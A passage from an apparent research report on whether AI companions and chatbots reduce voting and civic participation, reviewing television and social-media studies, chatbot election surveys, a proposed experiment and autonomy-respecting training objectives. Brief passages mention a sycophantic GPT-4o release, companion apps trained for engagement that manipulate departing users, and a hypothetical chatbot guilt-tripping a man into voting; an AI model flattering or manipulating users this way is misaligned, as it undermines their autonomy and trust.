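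In *From Couch to Poll*, Bühler and Dickens (2024) found that television reduced turnout in Canada only in districts with public stations, so public television is not always better for democracy than commercial television. Until 1958, a Canadian household could receive a public station or a private one, but never both. Both kinds of station showed similar amounts of entertainment, and newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in both kinds of district. But private stations carried more than twice as much local information, because it was cheap to make and offset the cost of importing American shows, while public stations covered the nation as a whole.

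Canadians who watched private television still got local news, but from a new source, while those who watched public television lost it. Politicians seem to have noticed, since Members of Parliament from districts with private television talked more about their local communities in debates and were more willing to vote against their own party.

Norway's public television also concentrated on national affairs, yet turnout rose, presumably because its viewers kept their local papers. Across these cases, turnout depends more on how much local news people still get after they take up a new medium than on who owns the medium or how much entertainment it carries.

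### Village groups and Italian children

Taking part in groups takes much more time than voting. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block some television signals. A typical village had 179 groups, including prayer circles, savings clubs, school committees and neighbourhood associations, and a typical adult went to almost one meeting a week.

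Each extra channel that a village could receive was associated with about seven more minutes of television and seven more of radio per person per day, since places with good television reception usually have good radio reception too. Villages also had about 7 per cent fewer groups for each extra channel. The average adult took part in about 4 per cent fewer kinds of group activity, and people trusted each other less. They had not replaced formal groups with informal get-togethers. Olken checked the result using the nationwide spread of private television after 1993, and found that each additional channel lowered the chance that a person belonged to any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points.

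These figures imply that each extra minute of television and radio a day reduces the variety of a person's group activities by 0.3 per cent. The regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks had been using it for at least fifteen minutes a day. If chatbots had the same effect as television in Java, fifteen minutes a day would reduce the variety of activities by about 4.5 per cent. But some chatbot use saves time, because a chatbot that drafts a report can get somebody home earlier. People in Java also went to many meetings that they could give up, while the tenant goes to none.

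Olken's findings about village meetings are the most awkward for the third premise. All the villages were building roads with public money and held open meetings to plan the work and check the accounts. Fewer people came to these meetings in villages with better television reception, but the same number spoke, the meetings were as likely to discuss corruption, and no more money went missing. Perhaps the people who stayed at home watching television would not have spoken anyway. Olken warns against reading too much into this, since television could have affected village government in other ways. Still, the findings show that attendance can fall without any measurable loss of control over officials. A tenants' group is less able to absorb such a loss, since it may depend on one person to call the first meeting.

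Television may do more lasting harm to people who grow up with it. In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi assembled Mediaset, an Italian network that showed soap operas, cartoons, films and quiz shows, but no news until 1991. Its signal quality varied from town to town because he had bought existing local transmitters. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, found that people who had early access to Mediaset as children were less civic-minded as adults and scored lower on cognitive tests.

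In an earlier version of the study, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), people who were under ten in 1985 were 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association when the signal was one standard deviation stronger. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Among people who were older when Mediaset arrived, interest in politics did not fall, and the evidence of lower membership was weak.

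Receiving Mediaset before 1985 also raised a town's vote share for Berlusconi's party by about one percentage point in 1994, when he first stood for office. Some of this increase came from older viewers, who had grown attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured him, but the programmes that made children less civic-minded had no political message.

The delay matters as much as the size of the effect. Researchers interviewed these Italians between 9 and 28 years after 1985, whereas experiments on AI companionship have lasted days or weeks. If chatbots affect teenagers as Mediaset affected children, experiments that short would not detect the effect. The comparison is far from exact, since Italian children under ten watched more than three hours of television a day, and teenagers who use AI for company are older.

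### More choice and wider gaps

American broadcast television benefited democracy in a way nobody planned. In the early evening, every channel showed the news, so people who had turned on the television for a comedy often watched the news instead. Cable and the internet let them choose entertainment at any hour.

For *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), Prior surveyed 2,358 Americans and interviewed most of them again a year later. He asked them to rank ten kinds of programme, from soap operas to news, and to say whether they had cable and home internet. Liking news made a large difference to voting among people who had both, but no significant difference among people who had neither.

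| Attitude to news | Share of sample | Chance of voting without cable or internet | Chance of voting with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it among their top three kinds of programme | 30% | 65% | 82% |
| Indifferent to it or disliked it | 53% | 69% | 64% |

These predictions come from Prior's model, which adjusts for education, income and many other factors. They imply that wider choice slightly raised average turnout. A gain of 17 points for 30 per cent of people adds 5.1 points to the average, and a loss of 5 points for 53 per cent subtracts about 2.7. The electorate would have become slightly larger and much less equal, with people who enjoy the news casting a larger share of the votes.

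Prior's results are weaker evidence than the results from rollouts because they come from a survey in which people reported their own votes. People who like news might also have used cable differently for reasons the survey didn't measure. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps*, by Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, describes the broader claim that more choice widens gaps in political knowledge as often stated but disputed.

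If Prior is right, conversational AI should push the same process further. A cable subscriber who avoids the news may still come across it while changing channels. Someone who opens a chatbot to talk about her sister will hear about the council election only if she or the chatbot brings it up. Meanwhile, people who already follow politics can get a better explanation of the council's budget than a newspaper would print.

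Prior also stresses that these gaps are voluntary. People who gave up the news had the same access to it as everyone else but preferred something different, so the free-choice objection applies to them.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Unlike early television, social media carry a great deal of politics, much of it from people the user knows. Facebook also reached most Americans too fast for researchers in 2020 to compare towns that got it early with towns that got it late, so they paid people to leave the platform.

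Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than fifteen minutes a day on the service. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week only. They ran this deactivation experiment with Meta, which owns both services but had no power to block the results.

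After the election, participants said which of six things they had done: gone to a protest, given money to a campaign, signed an online petition, tried to persuade someone how to vote, posted about politics, or talked about politics with someone they knew. The longer break from Facebook lowered an index of these activities by 0.167 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 43rd percentile. The longer break from Instagram lowered it by 0.090. Most of the fall came from posting about politics and signing petitions online.

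Part of that result is almost automatic, because a person without a Facebook account can't post on Facebook. The petitions are more interesting because nobody needs an account to sign one, but people often find them through friends who share them.

Allcott and colleagues found no change in turnout, in either self-reports or official voting records. They also found little sign of change in most of the index's offline activities. The experiment could rule out effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. That is impressive precision for an experiment of this kind, but too coarse for the effects at issue here. A rise in loneliness that lowered turnout by 0.15 points, for example, would have been about ten times too small to detect. The experiment also took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign that was almost impossible to avoid, whereas American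 television had reduced turnout mainly in quieter elections.

People who kept their Facebook accounts spent about 43 minutes a day on the app. Those who left spent about ten extra minutes a day on Instagram and other social apps, but only about one on news apps. The researchers couldn't observe how they spent the rest of the time. People who left Facebook or Instagram for the full six weeks reported getting political information about one fewer time a week than the control group, which averaged 26 times a week. Those who left Facebook were also worse at recognising recent news events. They may have become slightly better at spotting false stories, though the effect was not statistically significant.

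These results suggest that a companion could reduce a teenager's exposure to politics even if she sees her friends and goes to meetings as often as before. If an hour with a companion replaces an hour of scrolling, she may encounter less misinformation and bad temper, but she also misses the petitions and appeals in her feed.

Paid political messages seem to matter much less. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a second experiment, in which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political adverts from some users' feeds for the same six weeks. This had no detectable effect on participation or turnout among 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user would otherwise have seen 23 political adverts a week, mostly from the side they already supported. Many of the adverts about the presidential race asked for money. Together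 the two experiments suggest that something other than adverts draws Facebook users into online politics. Posts from other people are the obvious candidate, although neither experiment removed those alone.

Neither experiment changed how the services ranked ordinary posts. The Twitter study described earlier compared rankings and found that engagement-based ranking favoured angrier political posts, but it recorded what people felt and wanted to see, not what they did afterwards.

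### How AI companions compare

These cases suggest several features that affect how likely a medium is to reduce participation. The table assesses AI companions on each one. The last column is a judgment based on how people use companions now, and a product could be built differently.

| Feature | Evidence from earlier media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Draws people away from local news without replacing it | Lower turnout in America and in Canadian districts with public television | Unknown |
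| Carries little politics | Less interest in politics among Italians who had Mediaset as children | Yes, unless the user raises it |
| Takes time from groups | Fewer groups and emptier meetings in Java | Probably, to some extent |
| Brings news to people who weren't looking for it | Higher turnout in Norway | Rarely |
| Carries other people's calls to act | More petitions and political posts among Facebook users | Rarely |
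| People use it alone | No study here separates this from the rest | Yes |

AI companions resemble Mediaset more than Norwegian public television. They offer company and entertainment, bring up politics mainly when the user does, and rarely pass on a neighbour's request. The best evidence concerns whether a medium draws people away from local news, and nobody yet knows whether companions do. Their effect on turnout may depend on this, and they could not reduce turnout in this way among users who never followed local news.

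Using a medium alone has the least evidence behind it as a danger to participation, though it sounds like the most obvious one. Early television reduced turnout in America even though families often watched it together. Reading a newspaper is solitary, yet the loss of newspaper readers seems to have been a large part of why turnout fell.

The amount of use also differs. In 1950 the average American household with a television watched it for four and a half hours a day. If the effect on turnout were proportional to time, a companion that everyone used for half an hour a day would reduce off-year turnout by about a ninth as much, or 0.2 percentage points per decade. This is only a rough guide, because what people stopped reading seems to have mattered more than how long they watched. A voice companion might displace less reading per hour than television did. Gentzkow cites research finding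 that radio raised turnout in American elections for governor in the 1930s, and suggests this may be partly because people can read a newspaper while listening to the radio.

The analogy with television is weakest where a chatbot can do things that television couldn't. A viewer in 1952 who wanted to know who was running for Congress in her district had to wait for the station to mention it. The tenant can ask her chatbot who is running and what each candidate's record on rents is. Canada's private stations kept people voting by carrying news about their district. A chatbot could in principle be more local still and answer questions about a single street.

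But television had also made political information easier to get, and many Americans ended up with less of it. Gentzkow argues that television did even more to make entertainment easy to get, so people spent their time on that. A chatbot makes both even easier to get. It can explain the council's housing policy, but that will help the tenant only on evenings when she would rather hear about it than talk about her job. And if no reporter attends the council meeting, the chatbot has little to summarise.

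A chatbot also adapts to each user, which could raise or lower participation. If the tenant's complaints show that she cares about housing, it could tell her about a hearing next Tuesday, which no broadcaster could do for one viewer. If she enjoys talking about her sister, it could steer towards that instead, with far more precision than a network choosing soap operas for a whole country. Adaptation also means that no two people have the same conversation. The tenant and the woman downstairs might discuss a television programme about rents that they had both watched, as Norwegians discussed politics more often once television gave them political news in common, but neither hears what the other's chatbot says.

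Researchers measured television's effect by comparing places that got it early with places that got it late or had mountains blocking the signal. They can't study chatbots this way, because ChatGPT reached every county at about the same time and terrain doesn't block it. To learn whether talking to a chatbot changes political participation, they have to survey users or randomly assign who talks to one and about what.

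## Direct evidence on chatbots and political participation

Nearly all surveys and experiments on chatbots and politics concern chatbots that people use for politics, not for company. They therefore bear mostly on the fourth premise, that no other use of conversational AI makes up for the participation lost to companionship. If chatbots help enough people learn about candidates, register and find their polling stations, total participation could hold steady or even rise despite that loss.

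### How many people ask chatbots about politics

For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults in Britain around the time of the 2024 general election. Among chatbot users, 32 per cent had used them to look for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters. LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026) describes a later survey of more than 2,000 British adults, which found evidence that this use is increasing.

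American figures are lower. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of 5,273 adults surveyed in October 2026, just before the midterm elections, said they were using chatbots for information about those elections. Among chatbot users, the share was 15 per cent, about half the British rate. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and midterms attract less interest than a general election.

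*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey, reports that 76 per cent of these chatbot users looked for candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40 per cent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. Those practical questions seem the most likely to help people who intend to vote do so, but only about 3 per cent of all adults asked them. The answers aren't always good, either. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI with common voter questions and found that they directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

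Many of the people who ask chatbots about elections would probably vote anyway. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15 per cent expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Only 9 per cent of those who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress expected to, and they were also less likely to use any other source. Prior found a similar pattern among cable subscribers, where wider choice mostly benefited people who already liked the news.

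If loneliness from AI use lowered turnout by 0.15 percentage points, as in the earlier estimate, the 8 per cent who use chatbots for election information would have to become roughly 1.9 points more likely to vote to offset it (0.15/0.08). Resistbot's reminders raised turnout among its users by 1.8 points, so an offset of that size is conceivable, though it would not raise attendance at the tenants' meeting.

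Chat logs suggest that people rarely use AI to organise. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets covering 2023 to 2025. Politics came up in 3.9 per cent of them, under a broad definition that includes questions about courts, taxes and benefits. The table shows what users wanted in the roughly 249,000 political messages.

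| Purpose | Share of political messages |
|---|---|
| Information or explanation | 64.7% |
| Writing or editing | 13.0% |
| Summarising, translating or otherwise processing documents | 11.8% |
| Opinion and argument | 9.4% |
| Mobilisation, party organising, and help with public agencies or the law | Just over 1% |

The datasets don't represent all users, and the AI model's labels for the purpose of each message matched those of human coders only 64 per cent of the time. Still, these errors could hide a large amount of organising only if the model missed organising far more often than it mislabelled other messages as organising.

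Politics came up more often in long conversations. In the largest dataset, it appeared in 2.6 per cent of conversations with a single user message and 12.4 per cent of those with eleven or more. Long chats with a companion may therefore create more chances for politics to come up. Alternatively, political questions may take longer to deal with, in which case a long chat about something else would be no more likely to include politics than a short one.

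### Voter guides and voting advice

Researchers built an AI voter guide for the 2024 American elections, using nonpartisan data from the website Ballotpedia. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that they tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the guide said they were more likely to vote than people who used a source of their choice, and they felt less hostile towards the other party. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who doubts the fourth premise, but it covers only what people said they intended to do.

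In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a similar experiment and later asked participants whether they had voted. They recruited 1,463 Californian voters in October 2024. Half got a chatbot that used the state's official voter guide to answer questions, and the other half got a digital version of the guide. Everyone then took a quiz on one of three ballot measures, including one on rent control.

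People using the chatbot answered 89 per cent of the harder questions correctly, compared with 76 per cent for people using the ordinary guide. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to those questions. At the end, 12 per cent of the chatbot group clicked through to read about another measure, compared with 7 per cent of the guide group. But a week later, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide.

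After the election, 901 participants gave usable answers about voting. The chatbot group was 2.3 percentage points less likely to report having voted for president than the group given an official guide, with a plausible range from 5.8 points less likely to 1.2 points more likely. Ash and colleagues therefore found no clear effect, but their study was too small to detect a change of a point or two. Both the chatbot and the guide may also have encouraged people to vote, so comparing them could hide an effect of the chatbot.

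A third project aimed to reach people who usually don't get election information. Voting-advice applications, which compare a person's views with the parties' positions, tend to attract people who already follow politics. Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues tested a conversational version on nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party (Macdonald 2026). Participants' knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and 4 points on other issues.

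Sevi also reported "little effect on party preference or voting intention". "Voting intention" probably means which party people would vote for, because the abstract of the team's 2025 paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions*, mentions vote preferences and party evaluations but no result for turnout. On this evidence, the chatbot taught young people something about the parties, but it is unknown whether it led any of them to vote.

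The gain in knowledge may not depend on AI. AISI also ran trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups learned almost exactly the same amount. Someone who asks a chatbot instead of searching the web therefore gains little extra knowledge that could make up for a loss elsewhere. Any such benefit has to come from people who would otherwise have looked nothing up, and perhaps from questions too long or specific for a search engine.

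### Help with writing petitions

Chatbots can also help people write to those in power, as the tenant's did. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used this delay as a natural experiment, much as economists used the uneven arrival of television.

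The tool added 54 words to the median petition, which had been about 110 words long. Petitions used a more varied vocabulary, their sentences were harder to read, and they resembled each other more. Independent raters thought the petitions from after the tool's launch were better written and more persuasive.

None of this brought in more support. The share of petitions that got at least one comment within thirty days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 6.4-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. The number of people writing petitions stayed within the range that earlier trends predicted. Corpus and colleagues had to rely on a forecast for this last result because the number of writers had already been changing differently across countries before the launch.

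They suggest three reasons why better prose didn't help. The drafts may have lacked the local detail that persuades people, readers may have suspected that a machine wrote them, or authors may have felt less attached to a text they had hardly written and so shared it less. The study's results don't show which is right. The third would fit the case of the tenant who didn't send the letter.

Hackenburg's chatbots, by contrast, raised petition signing by 13 to 20 points. They asked people to sign, while Change.org's tool helped people already on the site write something. The settings differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that chatbots increase participation more by asking people to act than by drafting text for them.

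Chatbots may be more useful to people who already want to act. *The Dawn of Generative AI-Enabled Political Activism* (2026) examines how young Kenyans used ChatGPT and custom versions of it to mobilise during the June 2024 protests against a finance bill. The case is evidence that conversational AI does not only keep people at home, though it is hard to say how many of the protesters would have stayed home without it.

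### Persuasion is a different question

The best-known experiments on chatbots and elections test whether chatbots change which candidate people support. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Such experiments matter a good deal for who wins elections but very little for whether people vote at all, because persuading a Trump voter to vote for Harris doesn't change turnout.

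### Companionship and participation in the same people

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure both AI companionship and political participation in the same people. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether companions reduce participation.

A few studies cover either political use of chatbots or AI companionship. Hoffmann's *Hey ChatGPT, Should I Vote or Abstain?* uses a representative survey of 1,200 people in Germany, conducted in January 2026, to examine whether political use of chatbots could raise turnout. Even if people who ask chatbots about parties vote more often, an interest in politics could explain both habits. The findings also wouldn't apply to people who use chatbots for company, such as someone who spends her evenings talking to one about her job. Rainie and Husser surveyed people who use AI for company, but the chapters of their report cover attachment,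 influence and risks, not voting or civic life.

Researchers have studied political efficacy slightly more. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) measured it in 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle before and after they used an AI tool about local politics. The participants were already active in civic life, and half of them used the tool for seven minutes or less. The results may not apply to lonely people who have never heard of the tool, since their situation is very different.

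A survey could fill part of this gap. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February 2026 that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, and in October that 8 per cent used them for election information. A single survey with both questions would show whether these are the same people. Matching the respondents to official voting records would then show whether companion users vote less than others of the same age, education and voting history. A difference would not prove that companions reduce voting, but finding no difference at all would make that argument look much weaker.

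Experiments with purpose-built political chatbots can't substitute for this research, because their participants were paid to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* points out that such experiments measure the effects of political conversations once they happen, and that these conversations may be rare in everyday use. In the study's own test, which had 3,160 participants, one version of the chatbot argued its case only when the topic came up naturally. A voter-guide chatbot might raise turnout by several points among people who consult it, but that wouldn't show that a companion has any effect on users who never mention an election.

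Self-reports of voting are also a poor substitute for voting records, and stated intentions to vote are even less reliable. In the BallotBot experiment, 93 per cent of the group with the ordinary guide said they had voted for president, far above the national rate. People who volunteer for a study of ballot measures probably do vote more than most, but some may also have misremembered or lied.

Finally, these experiments, including the BallotBot study, compared one source of information with another, so they don't show how political participation changes when chatbot use replaces time with friends.

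### A study that could settle it

The experiment in which regular ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks is a good template for a decisive study. The new study would recruit registered voters who use any AI product for company and begin about three months before an election. A midterm or local election would be best, because television reduced American turnout mainly in lower-profile elections.

The researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. One would carry on as usual. Another would give up all conversational AI, and so lose both the companion and any help with candidates and polling stations. The difference in turnout between these two groups would be the net effect of conversational AI on voting, which is the subject of the fourth premise. A third group would keep using AI for work and information but give up personal conversations with it, to isolate the effect of companionship.

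The third group would be the hardest to run because a browser extension can block a website but can't easily separate a question about a lease from a complaint about loneliness. The researchers might have to supply an assistant that declines to chat about personal matters, and some participants would use a different one on their phones.

Researchers would use official records to check who voted rather than asking participants, which avoids false reports and keeps people in the analysis if they stop answering surveys, as many did in the earlier experiment. In short weekly questionnaires, participants would report how much time they spent with other people, whether they felt they could influence politics, and whether anyone had asked them to vote, sign something or come to a meeting.

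Detecting a small change in turnout takes a very large sample. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the turnout rates in the two groups. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If turnout is 50 per cent in one group and 49 in the other, the top of the fraction is 7.84 × 0.4999, or about 3.92. The bottom is 0.01 squared, or 0.0001, so each group needs about 39,200 people.

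Past voting predicts future voting well, so taking it into account removes some of the chance variation and reduces the number of people a study needs. The table assumes, for illustration, that past voting explains 40 per cent of the variation in turnout. But if a fifth of the people who agree to stop using AI carry on anyway, a one-point effect shrinks to 0.8 points on average, and the study needs more people to detect it.

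| What the study has to detect | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| One point | 39,200 | 78,400 |
| One point, taking past voting into account | 23,500 | 47,000 |
| The same, if a fifth of the abstainers don't abstain | 36,750 | 73,500 |
| 0.15 points, with neither adjustment | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |

The third group would increase the sample by half. At the $40 a week the earlier experiment paid, keeping 39,200 people off AI for three months would cost about $20 million. A government or a large foundation could afford that, though it would be one of the most expensive experiments in political science. An effect of 0.15 points is too small to detect in any study that pays people to abstain. Only a company with many millions of users could test for it, by changing how its chatbot behaves for randomly chosen users, as Facebook did with its election-day messages.

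A much smaller study could test the step before turnout, which is being asked to take part. Suppose 20 per cent of people who keep using AI are asked to vote, sign or attend something in a given fortnight, compared with 25 per cent of people who stop. By the same formula, a study with about 1,100 people per group could detect that difference. If there were no difference, the part of the argument that depends on lost contact would be doubtful, because people like the tenant would get as many requests from neighbours whether or not they spent their evenings with a chatbot.

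## Training objectives that respect user autonomy

A company could change how it trains a chatbot without waiting for such a study. It would first need an objective that is better than engagement or satisfaction and that it can score. One candidate is respect for autonomy, which means not changing what users want or do in ways they would reject if they knew about it.

To apply this definition to the tenant, a trainer would have to estimate how she would have spent her evenings without the chatbot, tell her the difference, and ask whether she minds. The definition allows influence. If a chatbot talks a man out of a payday loan, he would probably be glad to learn how it changed what he did.

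Respecting users' autonomy is different from satisfying them, because users express satisfaction before they know what a reply has done to them. It is also different from improving their welfare. Suppose a chatbot gives duller replies after eleven at night because its maker wants users to get more sleep. A user who sleeps better is better off, but the chatbot hasn't respected his autonomy if he would be furious to find out. The duller replies would be a service to him if he had asked for them.

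Civic virtue is a third possible training aim, and it can conflict with autonomy just as sharply. A chatbot might get a retired electrician to vote by hinting that his late wife would have been ashamed of him if he didn't. Turnout would rise, but he would have good reason to resent the manipulation.

The definition has two weak points. First, it depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The tenant's chatbot changed her evenings compared with having no chatbot, but perhaps not compared with television. Second, a chatbot can change the person who judges it. After a year of evenings at home, the tenant may think that tenants' groups are for busybodies and sincerely approve of how she spent the year, which is again the problem of adaptive preferences. Asking what she would have said a year earlier doesn't solve it, because people who go to university or have children often come to value things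 they once would have turned down. Her approval is better evidence if her earlier and later views agree.

### Asking users later

The most direct way to measure reflective endorsement is to wait some days or weeks and then ask. As an objective, this is

$$J_{\text{later}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[a_T(h,k)\big]$$

where $h$ is everything that passed between the user and the model $\pi$, $a_T$ is her approval $T$ days later, and $k$ is what she has learned by then. An ordinary thumbs-up is the case where $T$ is zero and she has learned nothing new.

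Waiting to see how a chatbot's advice turns out is slow, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome. An AI model predicts what would happen to a user who followed the advice, and the chatbot is trained on ratings that take this prediction into account. In a study with real users, chatbots trained this way helped people reach their goals more often, and satisfied them more, than chatbots trained on immediate ratings. This is encouraging, but the advice concerned matters such as which product to buy, where a bad choice soon becomes obvious. Predicting what happens if a tenant talks to her neighbours would be much harder.

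A delayed rating could change the scores of the two replies to the tenant. Three months later, knowing about the other letters, she gave the talk reply 3 out of 10 and the association reply 8. Suppose the company divides these later ratings by ten and combines them with the original scores, giving the later ratings a weight of $\lambda$. The other invented numbers stay the same.

| Weight on the later rating (λ) | Score of talk reply | Score of association reply | How often the model sends the talk reply |
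|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | Less than 1% |

The model ranks the association reply higher once the later rating has a weight of about 0.29, so a company wouldn't have to give up immediate ratings altogether.

However, this result assumes that she has found out about the other letters. Suppose tenants who got the talk reply and never found out rate it 9, because they remember some pleasant evenings. If a share $s$ of them find out, the average rating is $9-6s$, which is below the association reply's 8 only when $s$ is more than a sixth. If fewer find out, the talk reply still gets the higher delayed rating, just as it did with the thumbs-up. Tenants won't learn about the other letters just because time has passed, and the company can't pass on what other tenants have told its chatbot. It could instead ask,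 "If your neighbours had got the same letter, would you have wanted a suggestion to ask them?"

Delayed ratings also miss people who have left. A user who joined a tenants' association and cancelled her subscription is less likely to answer a survey than one who still chats every night. After forty evenings of conversation, nobody can tell which reply led to the rating, so delayed ratings are better suited to comparing two versions of a product than to scoring single replies. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, detecting a difference of 0.1 points between versions takes about 9,800 people in each group. A large company can find that many in an afternoon, but it then has to wait three months for their ratings.

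### Asking users what they want

A company can also ask users in advance what they want from a chatbot and have a model rank possible replies by how well they fit those answers. In a Twitter experiment, Milli and colleagues ranked tweets in a similar way, which reduced anger but also removed opposing views.

Stated preferences are more useful with chatbots than they were on Twitter, because a user can say what she wants in a sentence. The tenant might write that she wants to spend less time complaining about the flat and more time doing something about it. That would give the trainer a reason to prefer the reply about the association on the first evening, without anyone at the company deciding that she should be more active.

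People can only ask for what they have thought of, and few would think to ask a chatbot to remind them about their neighbours. A stated preference can also go out of date. If a user wrote hers in anger and a few days later wants only to be left alone, a chatbot that holds her to it is a nuisance. Many users will also never state a preference.

### Penalising changes in what users want

Instead of asking for approval, a trainer can try to stop the system from shifting users' preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues developed this idea for systems that recommend content, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A simplified version of the objective is

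$$J_{\text{shift}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(r(y_t,u_t)-\nu\,d(u_t,u_t^{\text{safe}})\big)\Big]$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's preferences at time $t$, and $r(y_t,u_t)$ is how much a person with those preferences values the item $y_t$. The penalty $d$ grows as the user's preferences move away from $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, the preferences she would have had under conditions the designers trust. The weight $\nu$ sets how much the penalty counts.

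Designers have to choose which preferences count as safe. Carroll and colleagues used the preferences a user started with and those she would have developed if the system had recommended items at random, since random recommendations don't steer her. They trained a model to predict how preferences would shift, added a penalty for shifts away from the safe preferences, and tested the method on simulated users. Recommenders trained with the penalty kept users' preferences significantly closer to the safe ones.

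The method has not had an equally convincing test on real people. Researchers can observe people's choices but not their preferences, so they have to assume how preferences lead to choices. The random baseline doesn't carry over to chatbots, because random replies would be gibberish. A reasonable substitute might be what the tenant would want after a month of using a search engine.

In her case, the penalty could fall on the reply she later prefers. The talk reply may leave her preferences unchanged, since she still wants a lower rent and only feels less angry about it. The association reply might lead her to enjoy reading council papers, a much larger shift from her original preferences, so the objective would penalise it.

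*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes the general form of this difficulty. It compares eight ways of defining a system's goal when the system can change what people want. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious. A penalty may therefore be more useful for monitoring than as a training objective. If users' interests narrow sharply after a new version comes out, someone should look into why.

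### Written principles

Leading developers now also write documents describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The training signal is a judgment, often made by another AI model, of how well a reply fits the written principles. Two of these documents directly cover engagement and reliance.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, that Claude shouldn't try to hold people's attention or make them dependent on it when this doesn't benefit them. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They say Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend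 is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

That is very close to the definition of autonomy above, except that Askell and colleagues also want Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing. They warn against paternalism and moralising to try to keep this concern for welfare from conflicting with autonomy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec in October 2025. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. The section has the highest level of authority, so neither users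 nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI has therefore put welfare ahead of choice on this point, since a user who knowingly wants a chatbot to be her whole social life can't have one under these rules.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is also one of the few company documents that mention civic life. In the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised, the company commits not to let its models be used for "undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". The phrase "used for" most naturally covers someone who sets out to suppress votes, and much less clearly covers a popular product whose users gradually stop going to meetings.

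Rules like these fail when training doesn't produce the behaviour they describe. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o came out in April 2025. OpenAI concedes that training can inadvertently teach a model to break the rules, and that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do. The company has released test scenarios to measure the gap and reports that compliance has improved over time. OpenAI also said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would test every future model for emotional reliance before release.

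The rules also apply to only some products. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Neither document binds a companion app that runs on another developer's model, and the clearest evidence of training for engagement and of manipulating users who say goodbye comes from those apps.

### Benchmarks for agency and companionship

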